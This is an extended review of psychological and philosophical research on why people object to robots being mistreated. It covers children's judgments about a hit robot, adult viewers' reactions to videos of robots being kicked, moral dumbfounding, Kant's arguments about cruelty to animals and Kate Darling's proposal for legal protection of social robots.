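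The children also overestimated Robovie's abilities. Two people in the next room controlled its speech and movements, and no robot of the time could have held such a conversation on its own.

### A book on the head

Solace Shen studied what children think of a robot their parents could buy. She recruited 120 participants, half aged 8 or 9 and half aged 14 or 15. Half of each age group met RoboMe, a toy humanoid about 30 centimetres tall with an iPhone for a face. The others met a virtual agent, the same iPhone on a stand, running the same program. Both were called Momo. For about eight minutes Momo chatted, told a fart joke, played music and returned a compliment, and the version with a body also danced.

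Then an assistant came in, supposedly to fetch a book, and asked Momo "How are you?" five times. Momo's program had no answer to this question, so it gave the answer to "How old are you?" The assistant said "This is frustrating!", hit Momo on the head with the book and left. Momo's face looked dazed, then blank, and it said it had lost some data.

Shen used the same three conditions as the Robovie study, and also asked about hitting a person, a pet and a basic phone in similar circumstances. The table gives the share of each age group who thought the blow wronged the victim itself. The figures for the person, the pet and the basic phone come from participants who had met the robot.

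| Victim | Ages 8–9 | Ages 14–15 |
|---|---|---|
| Momo with a robot body | 93% | 43% |
| Momo on a phone screen | 47% | 17% |
| A person | 100% | 97% |
| A pet | 100% | 100% |
| A basic phone | 3% | 0% |

Of the younger children who had met the robot, 70% said that hitting the basic phone was not all right, but almost none objected for the phone's sake. They could evidently tell damage to property from a wrong done to the victim, and they grouped the robot with the pet. This is what the welfare explanation predicts, and no other study supports that explanation as clearly.

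The younger children's reasons support the same conclusion. Of the 28 who thought the blow wronged the robot, 79% mentioned its emotions and 71% said the blow would hurt it psychologically, while only 36% mentioned physical harm. The teenagers more often appealed to fairness, for example, that hitting Momo was unfair because it "had trouble hearing".

### "Then they are still sad"

Some participants in both age groups said that Momo's feelings came from its programming but still counted. Shen had not seen this reason in earlier research and called it "artificial emotion". Of those who thought the blow wronged the robot, 36% of the younger children and 54% of the teenagers reasoned this way. Nobody said anything similar about the person, the pet or the basic phone.

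Answers in this category differ on whether the robot has feelings. One 14-year-old argued that if "this code is making them feel sad, then they are still sad". This participant thinks the robot can be harmed, so the welfare explanation fits. Another 14-year-old said "it looked like he cared a little bit, like it's programmed to", but didn't know whether Momo had real feelings. This sounds more like a response to a display, and the automatic response explanation would fit it about as well. Shen counted both answers as moral reasons on the robot's behalf. Without the artificial emotion answers and those that merely said Momo had emotions, the share who thought the blow wronged the robot falls from 93% to 77% among the younger children and from 43% to 30% among the teenagers.

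The experiment may also have nudged participants towards these answers. Right after the blow, the researcher told them she would have to check later whether Momo was "ok". The interview then began with Momo, and children may have guessed from her remark that she wanted them to take the robot seriously. The families were also unusually well off, with about two thirds earning more than $100,000 a year.

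### Do people grow out of it?

In every study Shen reviews that covers a wide enough range of ages, the oldest participants were the least inclined to think a robot could be wronged. Rachel Severson's 2010 study used the same strict standard, and its participants were asked about hitting Pleo, the toy dinosaur from the Geneva workshop. In that study, 42% of 7-year-olds, 52% of 10-year-olds and 12% of adults thought hitting Pleo wronged it. On a seriousness scale from 1 to 9, the teenagers in Shen's study who had met the robot rated the blow 5.80 on average, compared with 7.37 among the younger children.

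Adults made most of the comments about Spot and hitchBOT, so the 12% figure for adults is more relevant to public reactions than the 93% for younger children. If adults in general resemble Severson's small group of 26, few object to hitting a robot because they think it wrongs the robot, and most of the concern must have some other source.

Harm to people was one such source in Shen's results. Half of her 120 participants did not think the blow wronged Momo by the strict standard, but 36 of these 60 still rated its seriousness 5 or higher. All 36 had mentioned harm to people, mostly damage to somebody's property.

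The difference between children and adults may also be a difference between generations. Severson suggests that children who grow up with sophisticated robots may understand them in a way that lasts into adulthood. Heyselaar, by contrast, predicts that social responses to robots will wear off with familiarity. The 15-year-olds in the Robovie study were split. On a scale of 0 to 14 for how much moral standing they gave Robovie, about half averaged 2.3 and the rest 9.7, so some teenagers gave it as much as the younger children did. Only a study that followed the same children for years could show whether they change their minds.

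### Harm can create a mind

According to the welfare explanation, witnesses become concerned for the robot because they already believe it has feelings. But a child might see the book come down, feel at once that this was nasty, and only then attribute feelings to Momo, because a nasty act seems to need a victim.

Ward, Olsen and Wegner (2013) found in four experiments, reported in *The Harm-Made Mind*, that people attributed more of a mind to an unconscious victim when somebody had harmed it on purpose. In their stories, a corrupt nurse starved a patient in a permanent vegetative state, a caretaker stabbed a robot and a mortician violated a corpse. LiveScience's *Don't Hurt That Robot! How Morality Muddles Perception of a Mind* quotes Ward's explanation that people sense something wrong is happening, "so someone must be there to receive that wrong".

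The corpse is the most informative of the three cases because people don't think the dead feel pain. If harm can make even a corpse seem to have more of a mind, then the similar small rise that Wieringa and colleagues found for the stabbed robot George is weak evidence of what people believe robots are like.

In a fifth experiment, Ward and colleagues found the reverse with a victim who was clearly conscious. People who read about a woman called Sharon whose boss physically abused her thought her less aware and less able to feel pain than did people who read a version without the abuse. Earlier research on dehumanization had also found that people play down the minds of human victims.

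An experiment with a real robot suggests that these findings apply outside written stories. In *This robot stinks! Differences between perceived mistreatment of robot and computer partners*, groups imagined they had survived a shipwreck and chose which supplies to keep. One man in each group, secretly working for the researchers, read the choices aloud to a recorder, which was either a small Nao robot or a laptop displaying a similar face. The recorder always got the third and fifth answers wrong and apologised. In half the groups, the man just corrected it. In the others, he rolled his eyes, spoke to it condescendingly and said things like "This robot is stupid".

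Of the 80 people whose answers were analysed, those who saw the man insult the robot reported more mistreatment and felt more sympathy than those who saw him insult the laptop. They also credited the robot with more emotion than people whose groups had the same robot and a polite colleague. The robot followed the same script in both cases, so the man's behaviour presumably made the difference.

Witnesses may have been responding to the robot's behaviour rather than imagining a victim. When Nao apologised, it hid its face in its arm as if wiping away tears, which looks like crying after an insult but like a cute routine after a plain "no". The result is also less certain than the statistics suggest, because people watched in groups of three or four and could influence one another, but the analysis treated them as 80 independent witnesses. Each version of the experiment had only about six groups.

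### Which came first?

Harm can raise both perceived mind and concern, so it helps to study a robot that nobody has harmed. In *A Robot by Any Other Frame*, Wallkötter, Stower and colleagues (2020) had 99 people play a puzzle game with a Nao robot and then fill in questionnaires. People who attributed more of a mind to the robot also expressed more moral concern for it (a correlation of about 0.4). Harm cannot have caused this link, but a third factor might have. For instance, people who enjoyed the game may have given the robot higher ratings on both questionnaires.

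For a better test, the researchers had planned to increase how much of a mind people saw in the robot and find out whether concern rose too. In online tests beforehand, people credited the robot with more of a mind when a description emphasised its mind or when videos showed it behaving more sociably. But neither method clearly worked when people met the actual robot, and average moral concern was almost the same in all four versions, between 5.07 and 5.18. Since perceived mind had hardly changed, the experiment couldn't show whether changing it would affect concern.

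A video can shift people's beliefs about robot minds, at least for a short while. De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2025), in *Anti-Robot Speciesism*, showed 200 people a video of a professor who argued either that robots could have conscious minds or that they could not. Afterwards, belief that robots could eventually be conscious averaged 6.36 out of 10 in the first group and 3.02 in the second. An experimenter could show one of these videos and then a clip of somebody kicking a robot. If the welfare explanation is right, the first group should mind the kicking much more than the second. If both groups minded it equally, their concern would have to come from something other than the robot's welfare.

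De Freitas and colleagues also found a case where people attributed less of a mind to robots that were harmed. They asked people to imagine robots that were physically and mentally indistinguishable from humans. Some also read that the robots worked in radioactive mines, where radiation damaged them and led to an early death. These readers rated the robots' capacity to understand harm at 40 on a scale of 0 to 100, compared with 47 among readers who learned only how humanlike the robots were and 49 among those who read that the robots would eventually wear out. The difference in moral concern was larger. Readers of the mine description rated it at 35, compared with 51 and 49 in the other two groups.

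De Freitas and colleagues attribute this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of doing something that clashes with one's values. People who like animals but eat them tend to play down how much animals can suffer, and people who benefit from robot miners may do the same with the robots. In the story about the stabbed robot, the caretaker is plainly a villain and the reader gains nothing from the stabbing. But Ward's fifth experiment suggests another explanation. The robots in the mine were supposed to be mentally identical to humans, so readers may have treated them like Sharon, as conscious victims.

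On either account, people's view of a robot's mind depends partly on how they feel about its treatment. Someone who says that a robot feels nothing may be unconcerned for that reason, or may say it to excuse their lack of concern.

### What makes an artificial being seem worth protecting

If the welfare explanation is right, signs that an artificial being can suffer should matter most in making it seem wrong to harm. Ladak, Harris and Anthis (2024), in *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?*, compared 11 features in a survey of 1,163 people in the United States. Each person read 13 pairs of descriptions and chose, for each pair, the being that it would be more wrong to harm. For example, one being might cooperate a great deal with humans and express no emotions, while the other did the reverse. The researchers varied the features at random, so they could estimate how much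 each one affected people's choices.

People were 22 percentage points more likely to choose a being that expressed emotions to a great extent than one that did not express them at all. This fits the welfare explanation, but acting on moral judgments had at least as large an effect (24 points), and cooperating with humans added 18 points. Trying to avoid damage, which looks like a sign that something can be hurt, added only 12 points, less than a humanlike body (16 points).

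Ladak and colleagues suggest that people find artificial beings threatening and reserve the most moral consideration for those that mean well. Concern for welfare doesn't easily explain this, because a selfish being could suffer as much as a kind one. Still, people often feel sorrier for a nice victim than a nasty one, even when they know both are in pain. Some participants may also have thought it worse to harm a helpful being because people would lose its help.

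The survey made people choose between two beings even if they thought it was fine to harm either. The results therefore show what makes harm seem worse, but not how many people think it is wrong at all. The descriptions covered only behaviour and appearance, to avoid asserting that a machine could feel, so participants could treat "expresses emotions" as a sign of real feeling or as a performance, as Shen's teenagers did with Momo. When the researchers asked 20 other people to explain their choices, almost half said they had chosen beings with features that made them seem more human.

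### Children who attacked a robot in a shopping mall

Children don't always protect robots they see as humanlike. Coghlan, Barbosa Neves and Waycott (2019), in *Abusing a robot won't hurt it*, mention a study in which some children in a Japanese shopping mall kicked, punched and verbally abused a service robot when their parents weren't there. Tatsuya Nomura, Takayuki Kanda and their colleagues interviewed 23 of these children, aged five to nine. Most saw the robot as humanlike, and most had attacked it for enjoyment or out of curiosity about how it would react. About half believed the robot could perceive what they were doing.

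These children were about as old as Shen's younger group, nearly all of whom thought that hitting a robot wronged it. But an adult interviewed Shen's participants in a quiet room, while the children in the mall were playing, often in groups, with nobody to tell them off. Some of the children who attacked the robot might well have told an interviewer that hitting Momo was wrong.

This is compatible with the welfare explanation, which is about why people object to mistreatment and doesn't imply that everyone who thinks a victim can feel will be kind to it. Children bully classmates who they know have feelings. A bully may even need to believe that the victim notices, because teasing something that can't notice is no fun. A child could also believe that the robot perceives a kick without suffering from it, much as a car alarm does.

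The interviews can't show whether children who thought the robot could perceive abuse were more likely to hold back, because the researchers interviewed only children who had attacked it. If half of the attackers but nearly all of the children who walked past thought this, the belief might be restraining children after all.

### Should behaviour be enough?

Whether the robot was wronged is a separate question from what witnesses believe. The teenager who said that programmed sadness is still sadness came close to what the philosopher John Danaher calls ethical behaviourism. In *Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle* (2020), he argues that if a robot consistently behaves like a being that we agree has moral status, we should treat it as having the same status.

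Danaher argues that because we can't observe anyone else's pain directly, we infer that a friend or a dog is in pain from behaviour such as crying out, limping and avoiding whatever hurt them. If behaviour is good enough evidence for them, it should be good enough for a robot that behaves the same way. He does not need to claim that such a robot would definitely have feelings, only that we would have no better grounds for denying its moral status than for denying the dog's.

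Momo falls far short of this standard. A single dazed expression doesn't match the behaviour of a dog, and Momo couldn't answer "How are you?" Robovie seemed to come much closer. Over 15 minutes it conversed, played a game and gave reasons why nobody should shut it in a closet. On Danaher's view, a child who concluded that the experimenter had wronged Robovie was reasoning sensibly from what they had seen.

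But the child was wrong about where the behaviour came from, because the robot's words came from the people in the next room. The main objection to Danaher starts from cases like this. The philosopher Jilles Smids argues that behaviour is evidence of a mind only when a mind is the best explanation of it. Pain is the best explanation of a dog's yelp, because dogs have nervous systems similar to ours and have evolved to avoid injury. A toy's yelp is better explained by its designers wanting owners to feel sorry for it. Smids concludes that we should consider how a robot was built and what its designers intended, as well as how it behaves.

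Danaher's defenders can reply that a designed robot could still have a mind. If engineers copied a dog, including whatever makes it feel pain, the copy would feel pain, even if they had built it to sell toys. The objection is therefore strongest against robots with a few recorded cries and weaker against robots whose emotions affect their behavior. Shen describes research on robots with an internal state of "frustration", which would arise when something repeatedly blocked the robot's goal and would make it change its strategy. Such a state would be more than a display for an audience, though the robot might still not feel anything.

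## What viewers of robot abuse say is wrong with it

The children in the Washington interviews often objected on the robot's behalf. The fullest record of adults' reasons comes from the 201 people whom Yang and colleagues recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. The team published two papers on the study, in October 2025 and January 2026. Both describe the same people watching the same clips, so agreement between the papers does not confirm the findings.

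### The least anger for the most damage

Each viewer saw one of three kinds of abuse: someone tearing the legs off the six-legged "spider" robot, people kicking over the two-legged one, or people shoving and taunting the humanoid, made by the Chinese company Unitree. Viewers rated how humanlike the robot seemed and how angry and guilty they felt, and the face-reading software counted angry expressions that lasted less than a second. The table gives the averages Yang and colleagues reported.

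| Clip | Seemed humanlike | Anger | Guilt | Brief angry expressions per viewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider robot loses its legs | 2.01 | 3.04 | 2.70 | 0.01 |
| Two-legged robot kicked over | 2.52 | 4.19 | 3.46 | 0.42 |
| Humanoid hit and shoved | 2.76 | 4.12 | 3.15 | 0.06 |

The spider was the only robot to lose limbs, but it angered viewers least, by more than a point. The gap is moderate, about 0.6 of a standard deviation, so many people who watched the spider were angrier than many who watched the humanoid. If viewers had mainly minded the destruction of property, the spider should have angered them most, unless they assumed the other robots were far more expensive.

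Guilt followed the same pattern less clearly. Yang and colleagues wrote that both lifelike robots made viewers feel significantly guiltier than the spider did, but in their own comparison the difference between the humanoid and the spider was not significant at the usual threshold. They interpreted guilt as discomfort at watching abuse and doing nothing. However, the guilt scale also covered shame, and one viewer who felt "ashamed to be apart of the human race" was ashamed of the people in the clip.

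The result for facial expressions is weaker than it looks. The published average and standard deviation imply that the software counted only about 32 brief angry expressions in the whole study, from at most 22 of the 201 viewers. Nearly all came from people watching the two-legged robot, and a few expressive viewers could have produced most of them. Yang and colleagues suggest that this robot provoked a stronger bodily reaction because it was neither clearly a machine nor clearly humanlike, so viewers had no established way to judge its treatment. Viewers also rated it the eeriest of the three, so some may have frowned because they found it creepy, not because it was mistreated.

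The clips differ in too many ways to show what caused the gap in anger. The two kicked robots looked more like people and staggered when hit, which fits the automatic response explanation. Viewers may also have thought these robots could feel more, as the welfare explanation requires, but the researchers asked only how humanlike the robots seemed. The character explanation can also explain the gap, because the people in those two clips laughed, whereas some viewers thought the dismemberment was a test. One thought the person was "watching to see if the robot adapted to having shorter legs". The dismembered robot also resembled a spider, and some people dislike spiders.

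Bartneck and Keijsers avoided this problem by showing the same blows landing on a man and on a robot. Yang and colleagues could have filmed one person doing the same thing to three robots. They could also have added a clip in which nobody touched the robot, to measure how annoyed people are after watching 35 seconds of any robot video. Clips without mistreatment need to be chosen carefully, because they can affect viewers in other ways. Küster and colleagues included such clips and found that viewers thought Spot more conscious when nobody interfered with it than when somebody did. They think this is probably because the undisturbed Spot impressed people by opening a door.

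A robot's shape alone may matter less than Yang and colleagues conclude. *Perceptions of Moral Patiency Across Social Robot Morphologies* analysed 1,395 stories that 465 people made up about humans treating robots well or badly. Signs that the writer thought people could wrong the robot were mostly as common for mechanical robots as for humanlike or animal-like ones. But people asked to write a moral story may be more generous to a plain machine than people who happen to see someone break one.

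### What the viewers wrote

After the clip, viewers answered open-ended questions about what had gone through their minds, whether the treatment was morally acceptable, how they would react if the victim were an animal, and whether society needs rules to protect robots. Yang and colleagues used a questionnaire based on moral foundations theory to see whether people with different moral outlooks would answer differently. The theory holds that moral judgments draw on five concerns: harm, fairness, loyalty to one's group, respect for authority, and purity. They subtracted each person's average for loyalty, authority and purity from their average for harm and fairness to get a "progressivism" score, then divided the participants at the median, 1.63.

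Combining the two kicked robots, which viewers had found about equally humanlike, gave four groups:

- **Spider, lower progressivism (33 people).** These viewers were mostly curious. One "wondered how many legs it could lose and still move", and others thought that the robot's treatment was its owner's business.
- **Spider, higher progressivism (37 people).** They also thought that no moral question arose, but took more trouble to say why, and some were uneasy. The viewer who "irrationally" felt bad was one of them. Another wanted the law to treat robots like "a house, a guitar, a TV".
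- **Kicked robots, lower progressivism (68 people).** Many found the clip unpleasant and criticised the kickers. One called it "a bad reflection on the people kicking it around".
- **Kicked robots, higher progressivism (63 people).** This group wrote the most emotional answers. One viewer felt bad for "the poor little dude", and another said of future robots, "If they become sentient then yes, there should be laws."

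Yang and colleagues conclude that a robot's resemblance to people determines whether viewers extend moral concern to it, and that viewers' moral outlook shapes how they reason about it. They say lower-scoring viewers judge the abuser's character, while higher-scoring viewers think about the future. But higher-scoring viewers criticised character too. One wrote that the kickers' "inner bully" was showing, and the researchers call such criticism a prominent theme in that group.

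The ratings don't support a strong contrast either. Moral outlook made a clear difference to only one rating, people's willingness to be physically near the robot or touch it (5.97 for the higher group, 5.46 for the lower). It made no clear difference to anger, and the effect of the robot did not clearly depend on the viewer's outlook.

The labels exaggerate the contrast further. Participants rated harm and fairness at 5.73 on average and the other three concerns at 4.07, so most people in the "lower" group probably also cared more about harm and fairness than about authority or purity. Yang and colleagues still describe this group as having a conservative moral orientation. The median split also puts someone who scores 1.62 in a different group from someone who scores 1.64, and in the same group as someone who scores below zero.

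### Sorting the reasons

Few of the published answers clearly fit the welfare explanation. One viewer of the humanoid thought that robots should have "the right to exist", and another thought the robot should be able to defend itself. More often, viewers cited a robot's lack of feelings to explain why nothing wrong had happened. One wrote that the spider "can't feel any pain, so it's no big deal".

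The viewers who would protect robots once they become sentient accept the same principle. They think a robot's capacity to feel would justify laws, and by saying "if" they imply that the robot in the clip can't feel yet. A belief that the robot was suffering probably isn't what bothered them about the kicking. Other viewers set different conditions. One would want protections if robots came to live in people's homes "as family members", which is closer to Coeckelbergh and Gunkel's view that moral status depends on relationships.

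Several answers fit the cruel habits explanation. One viewer warned that someone who mistreats a humanoid robot may "eventually" do the same to an animal or a person, and another called it "a slippery slope". This worry doesn't require a lifelike robot, since the viewer who said we should not train people to depersonalize had watched the spider lose its legs.

The character explanation fits at least as many remarks. One viewer thought it was wrong "to get enjoyment out of harming something that can't harm you back", and another thought that copying a bully was disrespectful to one's own "character/soul". Neither mentioned a later victim. A third believed that a person who wants to mistreat a robot probably wants to mistreat people as well. This is about what the person is already like, whereas the viewer who wrote "eventually" was predicting a change. Other remarks, such as "If you bully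 a machine, would you bully a child?", could mean either.

The explanation that these responses are automatic fits the viewers who were surprised by their own feelings. One viewer of the two-legged robot wrote, "It was hard not to think of the robot as a living creature." Another found the treatment of a kicked robot cruel but added that it was "still a machine, without feelings". Someone who writes this could condemn the kickers' character or dismiss the feeling as a mistake. Viewers of the spider seem to have dismissed the feeling more often, perhaps because nobody in their clip was obviously behaving like a bully.

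Yang and colleagues mostly write that "many" or "several" people gave a particular reason, without giving numbers. The one exception is legal protection. Among the lower-scoring viewers of the kicked robots, roughly 40% (about 27 people) supported some form of it and 60% opposed it. The researchers attribute some of this support to a concern for social order, although the one supporter they quote asked for robots to be protected from mistreatment as animals are.

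Without counts of how many viewers raised each theme, the themes depend heavily on which quotations the researchers chose, and they chose differently in their two papers. In the later paper, both groups of spider viewers agree that robots need no special protection. In the earlier one, Yang and colleagues report "a strong counter-argument" from spider viewers who wanted regulation because cruelty to objects might lead to violence against living beings. Both summaries can be true if only a few people made that argument, but then it is unclear why Yang and colleagues call it strong.

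The earlier paper is also inconsistent about the humanoid. Its methods section calls the Unitree robot "fully humanoid", but its results call it "four-legged" and conclude that viewers pitied it as they would an animal. The later paper identifies the robot as the G1, which is a humanoid. Viewers evidently saw it as one, since a viewer in the earlier paper's discussion of the "animal-like" robot described an object "that resembles a human". Some people did compare it to a mistreated animal, but that can't have been because it had four legs.

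### How the questions may have shaped the answers

Asking people how their reaction would differ if the victim were an animal suggests that it should differ. The easiest answer is that animals are alive and feel pain, and nearly all the lower-scoring spider viewers said something like this. The question may therefore have led people to deny that robots have feelings when they would not otherwise have raised the subject. It could also have had the opposite effect on the next topic, since people who have just been thinking about cruelty to animals are more likely to suggest that robots should "have the same rights as animals", as one viewer did.

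Comparisons like this can change moral judgments. *Moral preference reversals* (2024) reports that people's moral judgments can fully reverse when the task changes, and concludes that people sometimes construct such judgments on the spot. A viewer who calls the kicking "morally reprehensible" on its own might call it trivial a minute later, when the alternative is kicking a dog. Both answers could be sincere. But some of the animal comparisons were spontaneous. Yang and colleagues list among people's immediate reactions that of a viewer who felt bad for the robot "like it was a mis-treated pet".

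Recruitment may have affected the answers too. Participants had to let a webcam record their faces, which excluded anyone who objected and may have made the rest more self-conscious. Online samples also tend to include more people who are comfortable with technology. But the participants were 43.6 years old on average, so the answers don't come only from students, unlike many of the laboratory results.

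### Reasons found after the feeling

Even if everyone answered honestly, the reasons they gave may not have caused their reactions. Psychologists call it moral dumbfounding when someone sticks to a moral judgment but can't give a reason for it. In the best-known experiment, people read about an adult brother and sister who sleep together once, use contraception, keep it secret and are happy about it. Most readers call this wrong, but the first reasons they think of, such as the risk of pregnancy, don't apply to the story. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued that moral judgments generally come from quick intuitions, and that people mostly look for reasons afterwards.

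This could easily happen with robot abuse. A viewer who feels a pang but thinks that robots feel nothing can't object that the robot is suffering, so they may point to the kickers' character instead. One viewer gave no reason, writing only that it "felt wrong even if it isn't human".

Edward Royzman and his colleagues think dumbfounding hardly ever happens. They asked 53 people whether they really believed the siblings' act would do no harm, and whether breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong in itself. Most accepted at least one reason for condemning the siblings. The researchers interviewed the few who did not, and only one was still dumbfounded.

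But people can agree with a reason that had nothing to do with their judgment, as McHugh, McGann and colleagues argue in *Reasons or Rationalisations*. They imagine two bored friends, one of whom suggests a swim, while the other says it's too much effort. When the first adds that a surfing competition will have made the beach crowded anyway, the second replies, "Yeah exactly!" The crowd is a good reason not to go, but the second friend had decided against swimming before it was mentioned.

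McHugh and colleagues tested this with 110 people, using the story about the siblings. Of the 22 who said that the siblings had done nothing wrong, 12 had accepted at least one of the reasons for thinking it wrong. Accepting a reason therefore doesn't show that it guides a person's judgment. When they excluded only people who had both accepted a reason and written it down themselves, 52 remained, and 8 of these admitted that they thought the act wrong but couldn't say why. Most of the original 110 still gave reasons.

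McHugh and colleagues propose that a reason should count as the basis of a judgment only if people come up with it themselves and apply it consistently in other situations. Yang and colleagues' viewers meet the first condition, because they wrote in their own words, but nobody has checked whether they apply their reasons consistently in other situations.

*Cognitive Load Can Reduce Reason-Giving in a Moral Dumbfounding Task* (2023) describes a larger experiment with 1,686 people. Those who had extra mental work to do gave fewer reasons and were dumbfounded more often, but their judgments did not change. This suggests that people can judge without first working out a reason. Reasons may still matter, since a person may have worked out years ago why incest is wrong and be too busy to reconstruct the argument now. That explanation is less convincing for robot abuse, which few people had thought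 about before they saw a video of it.

### Judging the kicker instead of the kick

Criticism of an abuser's character may be more than a convenient excuse. In *Acts, Persons, and Intuitions*, Uhlmann and Zhu argue that people judge acts and persons separately, and that a fairly harmless act can reveal a great deal about the person who does it. They had 98 Americans read about a man who either ate a dog that a truck had killed or kept a package of dried beef that had fallen off a delivery truck. Participants thought the two acts were about equally wrong (3.72 for the dog and 4.13 for the beef, on a scale from 1 to 7), but that the man who ate the dog had clearly worse moral character (4.70 against 3.55).

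Uhlmann and Zhu argue that a thief may just need the money, whereas it is hard to think of an innocent motive for a very unusual act. It is similarly hard to think of one for kicking a robot and laughing about it. Uhlmann and Zhu also cite an earlier experiment in which people blamed a man more for attacking a woman than for attacking her cat, but saw the attack on the cat as the clearer sign that he lacked empathy. Attacking a robot might therefore reveal a good deal about the attacker even if the robot doesn't matter at all.

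The same research is a reason to interpret viewers' comments cautiously. In another experiment, Uhlmann and Zhu compared a theft with a harmless but disgusting sexual act. Participants found it harder to explain why the disgusting act was wrong than why the theft was, but easier to explain why the man who did it was a bad person than why the thief was. So people who can't say what is wrong with an act may still be able to say what is wrong with the person. Yang and colleagues asked whether the treatment of the robot was acceptable, and many viewers answered by judging the kickers. They may have done so because they cared about character, or because it was the only part of their reaction that they could put into words.

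### Checking whether a reason matters

Researchers can test a stated reason by changing the feature it mentions. Waltzer, Samuelson and Dahl (2024), in *The centrality of reasoning in moral judgments*, did this with cheating at university. They collected students' accounts of their own cheating and their reasons for thinking it acceptable or not, then wrote scenarios that included or left out the features these reasons mentioned. If students had excused cheating because of a family emergency, for example, other students should be more lenient when the scenario contains one. Students' reasons generally fit their judgments of themselves and others, and Waltzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning is central to how students judge cheating.

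Students have had years to think about cheating, so their reasons may be better connected to their judgments than those of someone who has just watched a robot fall over. But researchers could use the method for robots by filming the same kick twice, once with the kicker laughing and once with a blank expression, and showing each version to different viewers. If the kicker's enjoyment is really what angers the viewers who criticise it, the laughing version should make people much angrier. If both versions make people equally angry, viewers probably thought of that criticism after they were already angry.

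The consistency check that McHugh and colleagues recommend would take even less work, because it needs only more questions. A viewer who objects to enjoying harm to something that can't fight back should also object to a player who laughs while tormenting a video game character. A viewer who thinks robot abuse is a slippery slope should worry more about a man who kicks his robot every day than about one who did it once. Someone who doesn't mind the game and sees no difference between the two men may still have a good reason for objecting to the kick, but probably not the one they wrote down.

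## Kant's argument about animals and the proposal to protect robots by law

Some viewers who objected to robots being kicked gave reasons similar to those the philosopher Immanuel Kant gave in the eighteenth century against cruelty to animals. One warned that a person who mistreats a humanoid robot may "eventually" do the same to an animal or a person. Another thought that copying a bully was disrespectful to one's own "character/soul". Kate Darling and others have used Kant's remarks to argue that the law might one day protect robots.

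### The man who shot his dog

Kant thought that only rational beings, who can weigh reasons and choose their aims, have moral status. In his view, people can therefore have direct duties to themselves and to other people, but not to dogs. As Flattery points out, Kant granted that animals are sentient but denied that sentience gives them moral status.

Kant's best-known example, from lectures on ethics he gave in 1784 and 1785, is a man who shoots his dog because it is no longer useful to him. According to Kant, the man breaks no duty to the dog, which "cannot judge", but he damages the humanity in himself that he ought to show to other people. Someone who is cruel to animals, Kant added, "becomes hard also in his dealings with men". By contrast, he praised the philosopher Leibniz for putting insects back on their trees after studying them.

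These words survive only in lecture notes. *Kant in the Classroom*, a guide to Kant's teaching, reports that most of the known manuscripts are copies of one earlier set of notes, so their agreement does not show that Kant put it exactly this way. According to *Does Beast Suffering Count for Kant* (2014), the only text on the ethics of animals that Kant authorised himself is section 17 of his *Doctrine of Virtue* (1797). There he allowed people to kill animals quickly and painlessly and to make them work within their strength. He condemned agonising, unnecessary experiments done only for speculation. He also held that people should be grateful to an old horse or dog for its long service, although he thought this was really a duty to themselves.

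### A prediction and a duty to oneself

These remarks contain two arguments that people often treat as one. The first is a prediction that cruelty to animals leads to cruelty to people. The artist William Hogarth had already depicted this in *The Four Stages of Cruelty* (1751), a series of prints in which Tom Nero torments animals, becomes a murderer and is dissected after his execution. DRZE's *Brutalisation Argument*, a page from a German reference centre for bioethics, uses the prints as an illustration. The first argument is the cruel habits explanation with animals in place of robots, and it fails if the prediction is false.

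Svoboda argues in *Duties Regarding Nature* that the prediction gives Kant only a weak case against cruelty. A person could beat animals, stop minding suffering and still treat other people properly out of duty. Kant's *Groundwork* describes a similar man, who is cold and indifferent to the suffering of others but helps them because it is right, and Kant thought this showed the highest kind of moral worth. If people can behave well without sympathy, then losing it through cruelty to animals need not harm anybody.

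Kant's other argument is that cruelty to animals is "opposed to a human being's duty to himself". Such cruelty dulls a person's feeling for the animals' suffering and gradually uproots a natural disposition that helps people to treat one another morally. Svoboda reads this duty as part of a general duty to improve one's own moral character. On that reading, a hermit who beats his dog does wrong even if he never meets another person. This is close to the character explanation, which doesn't depend on a later victim either.

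But Kant still relied partly on psychology, because he assumed that cruelty changes the person who practises it. If the hermit could give any number of beatings without losing his sympathy, it would be hard to say what he had done to himself.

### Crystals, plants and robots

The example of the dog does not fully apply to robots, because Kant wanted people to preserve a shared feeling of an animal's suffering, and a robot presumably has no suffering to share. Another remark in section 17, against "wanton destruction of what is beautiful in inanimate nature", such as crystals and plants, is closer to the case of robots. Kant thought that someone who smashes crystals for no reason weakens his own disposition to love a thing without wanting to use it, and that this disposition prepares people for morality. He therefore accepted that people can fail in a duty to themselves by what they do to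 a thing that feels nothing.

In his lectures, Kant had given a simpler reason for sparing lifeless objects, that other people may want to use them. This reason applies to a robot about as much as to any other useful object, such as a bicycle.

Kant's examples of lifeless things all came from nature, whereas companies build most robots to be useful, and few are beautiful. hitchBOT may be the best candidate for his argument, because its followers loved it even though it was of no practical use to them. Whoever kicked over a food delivery robot in Philadelphia probably did little damage to their own love of beautiful things. On Kant's view, mistreating a robot could be wrong, but his remark doesn't show that it is wrong in any particular case.

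### Darling's proposal

Darling made her proposal in a 2012 conference paper that became a book chapter in 2016. She explored whether the law should give social robots limited protection, modeled on animal abuse laws. A social robot is designed to engage people socially. Examples include Pleo and Paro, a robot seal that nursing homes use to comfort residents. Animal abuse laws are a useful model because they restrict owners as well as strangers. A farmer may not mistreat his own chickens, and a similar law could have stopped Pleo's owners from making the "torture" videos that appeared soon after its release.

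Kant's argument was only one of Darling's reasons for the proposal. In an essay based on the paper, she observed that people protect the animals they can relate to. Many Americans object strongly to killing horses for meat but eat cows, and no biological difference justifies this. Few people cared about early campaigns to save whales until they heard recordings of whale song. If laws about animals follow people's feelings more than facts about the animals, she argued, people may come to want similar laws about robots.

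To show how strong such feelings can be, she described a US military test of a six-legged robot that cleared landmines by stepping on them, losing a leg each time. The colonel in charge stopped the test because he thought it was inhumane. People who watched another six-legged robot lose its legs in Yang and colleagues' study were much calmer, so a law based on public feeling would depend on something that varies a good deal.

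Darling also argued that a law protecting robots could benefit children. Parents stop a toddler from kicking a robot pet partly because it is expensive and partly because the child might go on to kick a cat or another child. A law could discourage such behavior when the parents aren't there. It could also spare children the sight of older children "torturing" a toy like the one they love at home.

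Her Kantian argument is that our actions towards non-humans "reflect our morality", that "if we treat animals in inhumane ways, we become inhumane persons", and that this extends to robotic companions. The first claim treats our actions as a sign of our character, while the second says they change it. If mistreating a robot only reveals a person's cruelty, banning it would not make that person less cruel.

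Darling did not ask legislators to act at once. She pointed out that they would first have to define a social robot, and that a definition limited to robots designed for social interaction would leave out the landmine robot. They would also have to decide what counts as mistreatment and consider the drawbacks of limiting people's rights over their own property, which might include less investment in robots.

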